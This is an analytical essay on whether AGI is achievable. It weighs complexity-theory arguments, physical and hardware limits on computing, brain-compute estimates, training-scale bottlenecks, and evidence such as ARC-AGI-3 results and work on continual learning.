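The most precise argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities exists in principle. But they try to prove that no feasible method can find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour.

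They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. It takes up to *n* bits to describe a situation. Out of all possible behaviours *B*, some smaller set *B*ₛ is human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

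Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny and can shrink as situations get longer, provided it shrinks no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia needs to succeed only with a probability that meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made these requirements very weak so that failing to meet them would be more damning.

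A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The distinction matters for large problems because when *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The proof shows that a fast learning method would also solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver sees samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1. The solver knows that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and must say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. If Ingenia has a fast learning method, the solver can run that method on the samples, treating inputs as situations and labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If several attempts all fail,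 there almost certainly isn't one. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist. Like most results of this kind, the proof also depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that the hardest problems in the class NP have no fast solution.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call present systems "decoys". They argue that learning separate abilities and then combining them wouldn't help, because an easy way to combine them would also be an easy way to learn the whole.

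### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), identifies a gap between the theorem and the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem as learning from data on human behaviour, but their proof allows data from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof needs this freedom because it gives the learning method artificial data from Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still be useless on those data. The theorem rules out only a method that can learn anything at all, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s does not exist.

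To show the problem with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection used to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet computers have done it well since 2012. The proof would apply equally to learning whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

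Van Rooij and colleagues mistakenly reason from the worst case to a particular case. For example, it is hard in general to work out whether a long logical formula can be true, but it is easy when each clause has only two terms. To show that AGI is out of reach, they would have to prove that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use (people playing chess make legal moves, for instance). Typical cases are also much easier than the worst cases in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a June post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes AI and other advances as delivering most of the benefits that fast solutions to NP problems would bring, without breaking encryption.

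A defender of the proof could argue that machines can't learn some human behaviour, because people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including ones designed so that nobody can work them out from their results. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps are also behaviour, and seeing them could make learning much easier. Most complicated algorithms that people carry out probably also exist as computer code, which a learner could read. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key that is missing from the data, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result.

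Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that the real task is at least as hard as Ingenia's, since Ingenia works under better conditions than any real engineer. Guerzhoy points out that allowing arbitrary data makes Ingenia's task harder, possibly by more than the better conditions make it easier. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Proving that, or repairing van Rooij and colleagues' proof, would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

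Applying the theorem to AGI has two further problems. First, AGI has to do cognitive work well, not necessarily as a person would. A chess program, for example, can win with moves that no person would consider. Second, van Rooij and colleagues set a low bar, and a chatbot that answers questions sensibly even one time in ten beats chance by an enormous margin, because almost no random string of letters is a sensible answer. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about what happens as situations grow indefinitely, but it makes it hard to believe that the theorem's limit lies anywhere near ordinary human work.

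### No free lunch, and a theoretical ideal

Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a learner has seen 0 and then 0 in a sequence of three binary digits. The full sequence could be 000 or 001, and if both count equally, "expect the same again" is right exactly as often as "expect a change". The same holds for longer sequences and cleverer learners, including humans.

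People learn anyway because the world is not an arbitrary sequence, and some built-in expectations suit it better than others. Computer scientists call these expectations inductive biases. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that developers may never find good inductive biases for AGI, but knows of no proof that they can't.

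Computability sets another limit. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. AGI could not do this, but there is no sign that people can either, and AGI only has to match people. Genewein and colleagues list this limit and Gödel's theorem among the constraints on even a superintelligence, and add that such limits make it hard to predict whether any particular ability is possible.

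Their own theoretical argument points the other way. It starts from AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the report. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world. It gives simpler environments more weight, so one whose shortest description is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent can do better on average across all computable environments, using those starting weights. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule this out because they apply when every problem has equal weight.

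Landgrebe and Smith say that a complex system may well be computable once its dynamics are known, but that nobody can obtain the model. AIXI is relevant to this dispute because it starts without a model and uses experience to narrow down all the computable ones. It doesn't need its environment to be ergodic or to stay the same over time.

AIXI is uncomputable, but programs can approximate it and get better with more computing power. The crude versions need rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal improvement. Genewein and colleagues see a link to present methods, because training a large network to predict text is also a limited way of finding the simple patterns behind the data. They think today's approach, with planning added, might reach even superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers". But they call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and don't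 rule out that basic flaws in the approach will soon appear. Their caution seems right, because studying an ideal agent with unlimited computing power does little to show how much a real one needs.

### The brain as proof of possibility

Brains are made of ordinary matter and have general intelligence, so no law of nature can forbid a physical object from having it. This argument extends to computers only if a computer can reproduce whatever the brain does that matters for intelligence. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger claim, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this is a conjecture, but most researchers accept something like it, and there is little evidence for Penrose's uncomputable physics. The arguments so far make it hard to justify putting the probability of a permanent barrier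 above a few per cent.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is computation, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. The comparison is weak because, unlike flying pigs, billions of working brains already exist, so some physical process must have produced a working design.

Guerzhoy turns this into an argument about tractability. If no feasible physical process could be expected to produce creatures with human-level language, then either the supposedly hard problems in NP have fast solutions, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the fast solutions more believable. But Guerzhoy's reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests a less dramatic possibility, that this particular problem may not be hard even if NP problems are hard in general.

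Human intelligence may also have evolved by luck. However rarely intelligence evolves, only creatures on planets where it did can wonder about it, so human existence is little evidence of how difficult evolution's search was. Children are better evidence because nearly all of them learn to talk and reason within a few years, which a lucky planet can't explain. Learning must therefore be feasible from the right starting point. But the brain's example doesn't show what that starting point contains, how long developers will take to find an equivalent, whether they can run it quickly and affordably on chips, or whether today's networks have all the necessary abilities. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect AGI to take another century.

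## Do the laws of physics stand in the way?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and takes up little more than a litre, so physics allows general intelligence that is compact and uses little power. But physical limits could still make AGI on chips too slow or too expensive to be useful. Some of these limits apply to every possible computer. Others apply only to today's silicon chips and networks, and engineers will reach the limits of silicon long before the universal ones.

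### Limits on any computer

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy it takes to erase information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the lost disorder simply vanish. It has to reappear in the surroundings as heat, and the minimum amount is

*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by that figure gives a budget of roughly 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second.

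Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that is still widely used, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. (Nvidia advertises twice that figure because it assumes the chip can skip half the work.) The chip draws up to 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chip would still use about 250,000 times the minimum energy.

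Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps and erase almost nothing, though nobody has built a useful machine that works this way.

The other physical limits are even further from being reached and have no practical bearing on AGI. Hans Bremermann combined quantum mechanics with Einstein's *E* = *mc*² and calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. For an object with the size and mass of a brain, that limit is about 10⁴² bits, while the main memory of an H100 holds less than 10¹².

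### How much computing does a brain do?

Limits on chips matter more if AGI needs a great deal of computing, and the brain is the usual reference point for how much it needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

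One of Carlsmith's methods is to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and a typical cell fires once every one to ten seconds, so synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce what one signal does, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

To get from there to 10²⁰, each signal would have to stand for something like a million operations. This is conceivable, since a great deal of chemistry goes on inside a cell, but the brain's limited energy supply makes it less likely. At 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, 20 watts would be enough for only 7 to 70 bit erasures per operation, so the brain would have to work very close to Landauer's limit. Nerve cells seem to use far more energy than that. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998, from measurements on the eyes of flies,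 that sending one bit across a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, which is roughly 300,000 times the minimum energy. Chemistry within a cell may take less energy than signals between cells, so this doesn't rule out the higher figures, but Carlsmith's range looks much better supported.

The difference largely determines the lowest probability in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation, a 16% chance that running AGI will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043. They think current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expect it to improve at most 100-fold in fifteen years, which would still leave it about 1,000 times less cost-efficient. They also think it 80% likely that AGI will need between one ten-thousandth of the brain's computing and 10,000 times as much.

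A bell curve that fits this description gives a 17% chance that AGI needs at least a thousand times less computing than the brain, which is close to their figure. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ replaces their estimate of the brain's computing and nothing else changes, the brain's requirement falls by about five and a half orders of magnitude, which puts hardware two and a half orders ahead instead of three behind. The chance of AGI below $25 an hour then rises to 79%. Their overall estimate for transformative AGI rises from 0.4% to about 2%, and it would rise further if they also revised the step about chip production, which depends on the same requirement.

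An artificial worker that needed 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second would require 100,000 to a million H100s, which would draw 70 to 700 megawatts. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $3,500 to $35,000 an hour. If the worker needed only 10¹⁵ operations a second, one H100 would be enough, and the electricity would cost less than 4 cents an hour.

AGI may need more or less computing than a brain. Present systems suggest that a lot of cognitive work is possible with much less. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At about two operations per parameter and 50 tokens a second, that is about 4 × 10¹² operations a second. Ten thousand copies together would still use less than a thousandth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure for one brain. However, DeepSeek-V3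 is far from AGI, and the best models are probably larger.

### What falling prices imply

Genewein and colleagues cite two measurements of how quickly the price of achieving a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen since 2023. The price fell by a factor of five to ten a year in one and by an average of thirteen a year in the other. Even a fivefold annual drop adds up to a hundredfold drop in under three years, as much as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected from hardware in fifteen. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because they treated savings from better software separately. Stronger competition between sellers also lowers prices, but it can't do so indefinitely.

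Genewein and colleagues more cautiously assume that costs fall to a quarter each year, counting only better hardware and better methods. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An AGI that cost $2,500 an hour at first would cost $25 a little over three years later. High running costs therefore seem more likely to put a few years between expensive and cheap AGI than to rule out AGI by 2043. But these trends are for abilities that AI already has, so they can't be used to predict what the first AGI will cost.

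### How much better can transistors get?

A transistor is an electrical switch, and most of the energy a chip uses goes into charging and discharging its transistors and the wires between them. That energy rises with the square of the voltage, so engineers would like to lower the voltage, but heat limits how far they can. At room temperature, changing the current through an ordinary transistor by a factor of ten takes at least 60 millivolts, and a good switch has to pass many thousands of times more current when it is on than when it is off. If the voltage is too low, transistors leak current when they should be off. Sanders studied possible ways around this limit for a doctorate at Stanford, including magnetic, optical and reversible computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see no real successor to the transistor and expect most future gains to come from chip design.

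In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated how energy-efficient the standard kind of silicon chip could become. They added up the energy used by switching, wires and leakage, and found a maximum of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This is about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times.

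The pace of improvement suggests roughly when chips would reach that ceiling. The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.34 a year, according to a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues that Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. If that continued from 2023, chips would reach a 50-fold gain around 2036, a 200-fold gain around 2041 and a 1,000-fold gain around 2047. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed almost the same pace, a 100-fold gain in fifteen years, which is a factor of 1.36 a year. Performance per dollar has risen faster, by 49% a year since 2023, according to an August 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that Heffernan also cites. That would add up to a 400-fold gain over fifteen years if it lasted.

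An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, was more pessimistic. It predicted that GPUs, the processors behind most AI, would stop improving between about 2027 and 2035 because their transistors could not shrink any further. In that model, transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all past progress, and a single GPU can perform at most 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 32-bit numbers.

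AI companies have since moved to shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits and less memory, so the forecast covers only part of what makes a chip useful for AI. Heffernan also cites a study of Nvidia's data-centre chips by Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in which speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones. Heffernan attributes the gains more to specialised circuits and lower precision than to denser transistors. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* says that, for buyers who care about price, transistor density stopped improving more than a decade ago. AI still became much more capable over that decade. But designers can't specialise a circuit indefinitely, so the warning may have come too early and still prove correct.

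### Moving the data

A chip's speed is wasted while it waits for data. An H100 can do about 300 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. To produce a token, the chip has to read the language model's parameters from memory, and if it is serving only one person, it does very little arithmetic with each of them. Companies get around this by serving many people at once, so that the chip does more arithmetic with each parameter it reads.

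SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, grows two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs. Memory latency, the wait before the data start to arrive, has not improved. In one example, the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 should allow up to 3,047 tokens a second for a single user. GPUs fall far short of that in practice because starting and coordinating many small programs takes too long.

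Similar delays arise between chips when thousands of them train one model. Michael Kagan, Nvidia's chief technology officer, says in Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan* that without good networking, a job that could use 1,000 GPUs might be able to use only ten. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the networking, but these delays do limit the size of a single training run.

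In each step of training, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate how to adjust its parameters. They must share the result before the next step can start. Within a step, the data pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. Extra chips shorten the arithmetic but not the delays in passing data through the layers and sharing results. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text improves the model little.

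Some round numbers show how this becomes a ceiling. Suppose that the delays add up to at least 10 milliseconds per step. Three months then have room for about 800 million steps. If each batch contains 4 million tokens, the model can learn from at most 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule of thumb is one parameter for every 20 tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest possible run is then

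6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁴) × (3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated that in a three-month training run, chips would start to spend a lot of time waiting for data above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run above about 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible. The largest run at the time used about a hundredth of the lower figure. Heffernan cites Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027 and 10³¹ a little over four years later.

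The ceiling can rise, however. Doubling either the batch size or the length of the run quadruples it, because it grows with the square of the number of tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers could allow much larger runs. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues later found, in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, that the largest useful batch grows with the amount of training data. This is mildly encouraging, because very large runs should then be able to use larger batches than today's. Developers also use a growing share of their compute to have models attempt many problems separately and learn from the results, and the separate attempts need much less communication. Companies can also use more compute in total than a single run allows, by using other chips for experiments or for running AI researchers.

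### Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that hardware has almost no room left to improve. Dettmers developed widely used methods for running AI models with numbers stored in fewer bits, but left that field in 2024, partly because of diminishing returns (*My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, 2026).

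The essay argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with fetching data from a distance, so memory now takes up almost the whole area of a chip. Designers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but its memory could never supply data fast enough to keep it busy. In Dettmers's view, GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, apart from one-off improvements such as specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and the moves to 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers 47 AI chips, also dates the new number formats to 2016 and after. There is little room to go below four bits. Dettmers thinks further changes will only trade speed against memory, and that better server racks and data centres will stop helping much by 2026 or 2027.

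Dettmers holds that each further improvement of the same size in AI takes exponentially more resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, companies could make steady progress with roughly steady increases in spending. Once GPUs stop improving, spending has to grow exponentially, and Dettmers expected scaling to become physically infeasible after one or perhaps two more years.

Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not supply the energy for a larger brain. But that limit depends on how much food a body can digest, so it doesn't apply to data centres.

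Dan Fu, who helped develop a widely used method for speeding up language models and leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied within a week. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often used only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity, and chips that answer users' requests often use less than 10%. Fu added that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they were weak evidence of what clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs would produce.

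Dettmers and Fu focus on different factors that determine the compute in a training run. That compute is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the time they run and the share of the top speed they actually reach. Dettmers argues that top speed has nearly stopped rising, while Fu argues that the share can still rise a lot. Much of the unused capacity exists because chips are waiting for memory, a problem Dettmers also raises. Whether software can recover that capacity is an empirical question, and Fu's past work on FlashAttention is evidence that it sometimes can. FlashAttention keeps intermediate results in a chip's small, fast memory instead of sending them back and forth to slower memory, and it made training the language model GPT-2 about three times faster.

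NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that a large model trains 1.9 times as fast with its four-bit number format as with 8-bit numbers and answers requests up to three times as fast, with a loss of about one percentage point on most tests. Most models of 2025 had not yet used this speedup, but it is the last or nearly the last to be had from using fewer bits per number.

Fu's headroom is small compared with present growth in training compute. Raising the share from 20% to 60% and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training would together give a 5.7-fold gain. At the fivefold yearly increase that Heffernan reports, that equals 13 months of growth. The tenfold gain that Together AI hopes for would equal 17 months.

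Dettmers's forecast has not done well so far. The essay suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, but the mathematical proofs and the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic followed in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is also hard to reconcile with a standstill in performance per dollar, although some of that gain probably comes from the improvements that Dettmers says nobody can repeat. Dettmers's deadline for scaling is the end of 2027, so that part of the forecast could still be right.

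Even then, the title's claim would not follow, because a limit on compute can rule out AGI only if AGI needs more than the limit allows. Estimates of the brain's computing power alone differ by a factor of more than 100,000. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers and Fu agreed about how useful AI agents already are. Fu said that agents can now write GPU software, the skill needed to use the spare capacity.

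### Would reaching a limit stop progress?

If Ho and colleagues are right and energy efficiency has kept to its trend since 2023, silicon chips can become roughly 80 times more energy-efficient before they reach their physical limit, which will take about fifteen years. Many forecasters expect AGI well before then.

If chips stopped improving today, but spending on them kept growing 2.5-fold a year and methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold. A thousandfold gain would arrive seven months late and a millionfold gain fourteen months late. If slower compute growth also slowed progress in methods, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the delays would be about 1.3 and 2.5 years.

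However, the millionfold case assumes that spending rises more than 500-fold in seven years, which can't happen. Without better chips, electricity use would rise about as much. Better hardware lets compute keep growing after budgets stop growing. If hardware stopped improving too, only better methods would be left, and on the assumptions of Whitfill and colleagues, those would also improve more and more slowly. In that case, a delay of ten years or more is quite possible if AGI is still many orders of magnitude away.

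Physics could keep AGI expensive if the brain really performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and AGI needs as many. Even silicon chips 200 times more efficient than the H100 would then use $18 to $180 of electricity an hour for each artificial worker. Companies could still build AGI for problems worth that much, but making it cheaper than most human workers might have to wait for a replacement for the transistor.

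## Are essential scientific ingredients still missing?

Computing power is useful only if developers know what to run on it. They currently build the leading systems in stages. First they train a large network to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing (pretraining). Then they train it further on selected examples and on tasks where a program can reward success (reinforcement learning). According to Genewein and colleagues, this later training has started to use more compute than pretraining. Finally, developers freeze the network's parameters and release it as a large language model. After that, users get better results mostly by giving the model more time to reason, or by giving it tools and documents.

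Critics of this approach make two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that larger versions of the same systems won't become AGI unless developers add something. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus on that and expect additions such as better memory to be necessary. The stronger claim is that no addition will be enough and developers need a different kind of system. Someone can accept the weaker claim and still expect AGI very soon, as Hassabis does, according to Tom's Guide.

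### Who thinks present methods fall short

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 researchers, most of them academics, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about whether scaling those approaches would be enough, not about when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the result as evidence against early AGI. The approaches have also changed since then, with far more reinforcement learning and much longer reasoning. AGI could still arrive in 2028 even if the 76% were right about the methods of early 2025.

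Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds the stronger view. In a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build an alternative at a startup, AMI Labs.

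Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, took a similar position in a September 2025 interview, objecting that language models imitate what people write and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. This surprised some readers of Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which supporters of scaling like to quote because it argues that general methods using more compute beat hand-built ones. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models generalise much worse than people do and that the field was returning to an age of research. Sutskever expected a system that learns like a human to arrive in 5 to 20 years. Both spoke before the results of 2026, so their remarks are poor evidence of their current views. Marcus has seen those results and still doesn't expect AGI this decade.

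François Chollet has done the most to make the disagreement testable. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He had designed a series of tests, ARC-AGI, to measure what was missing.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The early ARC tests were abstract visual puzzles. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) cited them as evidence that language models can't reason, because the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

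The third version, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games need no language or outside knowledge, so memorised facts are little help. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two of those systems failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The foundation, which runs the tests, reviewed 160 recordings of play. In one common failure, a model correctly learned what a single action did but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

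Less than six months after the launch of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an eightfold improvement.

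The number of actions is better evidence than the score on whether AI needs far more experience than people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could win, and admits it was wrong.

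Astra also built the kind of model of its surroundings that earlier systems got wrong. It wrote game rules as logical statements in its own shorthand. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote programs to predict what would happen and compared the predictions with what it saw.

None of this makes Astra an AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim it does. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. They are also short. The human testers played about nine in a 90-minute session, so each game measures roughly ten minutes of learning, whereas an employee keeps learning for years.

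Language models also still learn very inefficiently during training. A leading model may train on 20 trillion tokens, about 500,000 times as many as the perhaps 40 million words a four-year-old has heard. That gap is less serious if pretraining substitutes for evolution as well as childhood. It matters most if AGI has to learn new skills the way models learn in training, rather than the way Astra learned the games.

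### Lasting learning and memory

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training ends. A new employee may misread a client's requests in the first week but rarely by the third month. A language model's parameters don't change while it works, so it loses what it learned on one task before the next unless the model or a person saves it.

If developers keep adjusting a network's parameters to teach it new tasks, they can destroy old abilities, because the network uses the same parameters for many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Xiao Wang and colleagues tested it in *TRACE* (2023) by training language models on eight sets of tasks in sequence, including programming and texts in several languages, and then retesting their general abilities. A 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 solved 28.8% of a set of school mathematics problems before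 this training and 2% afterwards.

Adam Zweiger and colleagues tried a cleverer method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). A model read a short passage, wrote its own study notes, trained on them, and then answered questions without access to the passage. It got 47% right, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself and 32.7% with no training. But when it studied several passages in a row, its scores on the earlier ones fell.

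Both experiments used small models that are now old, so they don't show how badly a leading model of late 2026 would forget. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material into each new round of training, but this makes each round more expensive.

The alternative is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and store what it learns in files it can consult later. Genewein and colleagues note that some people already count this as continual learning, since notes, software tools and worked solutions can save a model effort later. This should work well for facts and procedures, but it is less promising for skills that people can't put into words. Kannegieter quotes a journalist and an AI researcher who keep finding that experts know answers nobody has written down. An AI system that can't absorb such knowledge on the job may never get it, since it isn't in the training data either.

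Astra's two scores show how much memory can matter. With its reasoning setting switched off, the model scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, compared with 62.7% at full reasoning effort with the standard one. On the games it solved in both setups, it also used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's harness. So a large part of what looked like weak reasoning came from losing earlier thoughts, which engineers could fix without a new theory of intelligence.

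But they have fixed it only within a game. Memory over weeks or months is harder because, in the standard design, a language model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways around this: systems that search a large store for relevant material, and new designs whose work grows only in proportion to the length. Neither guarantees that the model will identify which old detail matters. Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of reasoning over long texts, according to The Next Web.

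### Reasoning and reliability

In 2024 it was still reasonable to ask whether language models could reason. Kannegieter cited GPT-4's arithmetic, which was right less than 10% of the time once numbers reached five digits. Models that had learned "A is B" also often failed to infer "B is A". By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. That score and this year's proofs settle the question. Even if language models only match patterns, they can produce new mathematics that way.

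The remaining complaint is that the same systems are unreliable and still fail on simple steps. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The Next Web reports that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra. That is a big improvement in one generation, but Astra still gives a wrong answer in about half the cases where it should admit that it doesn't know.

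Small error rates matter a lot in long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time. The calculation is too harsh on agents that check their work, because they can catch an error at step 20 before it ruins step 80. It does explain why a tenfold reduction in errors can look like a new ability. It also suggests that steady improvement may be enough here, without a breakthrough.

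### The physical world

LeCun's main objection is that text contains too little of the world. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* sets out the comparison behind it. A language model that trains on 20 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, takes in 60 terabytes. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain around 2 megabytes a second, which makes

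16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun rounds this to 100. By this count, a small child has received more data than the largest language models, and nearly all of the child's data is about how objects look and move.

The comparison shows that there is a lot of information outside text, but not that intelligence needs it. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes add nothing new. Children who are blind from birth grow up to reason well with a small fraction of the data. These children do have touch, hearing and a body to experiment with, which a model trained only on text lacks. But developers already train models on images, sound and video.

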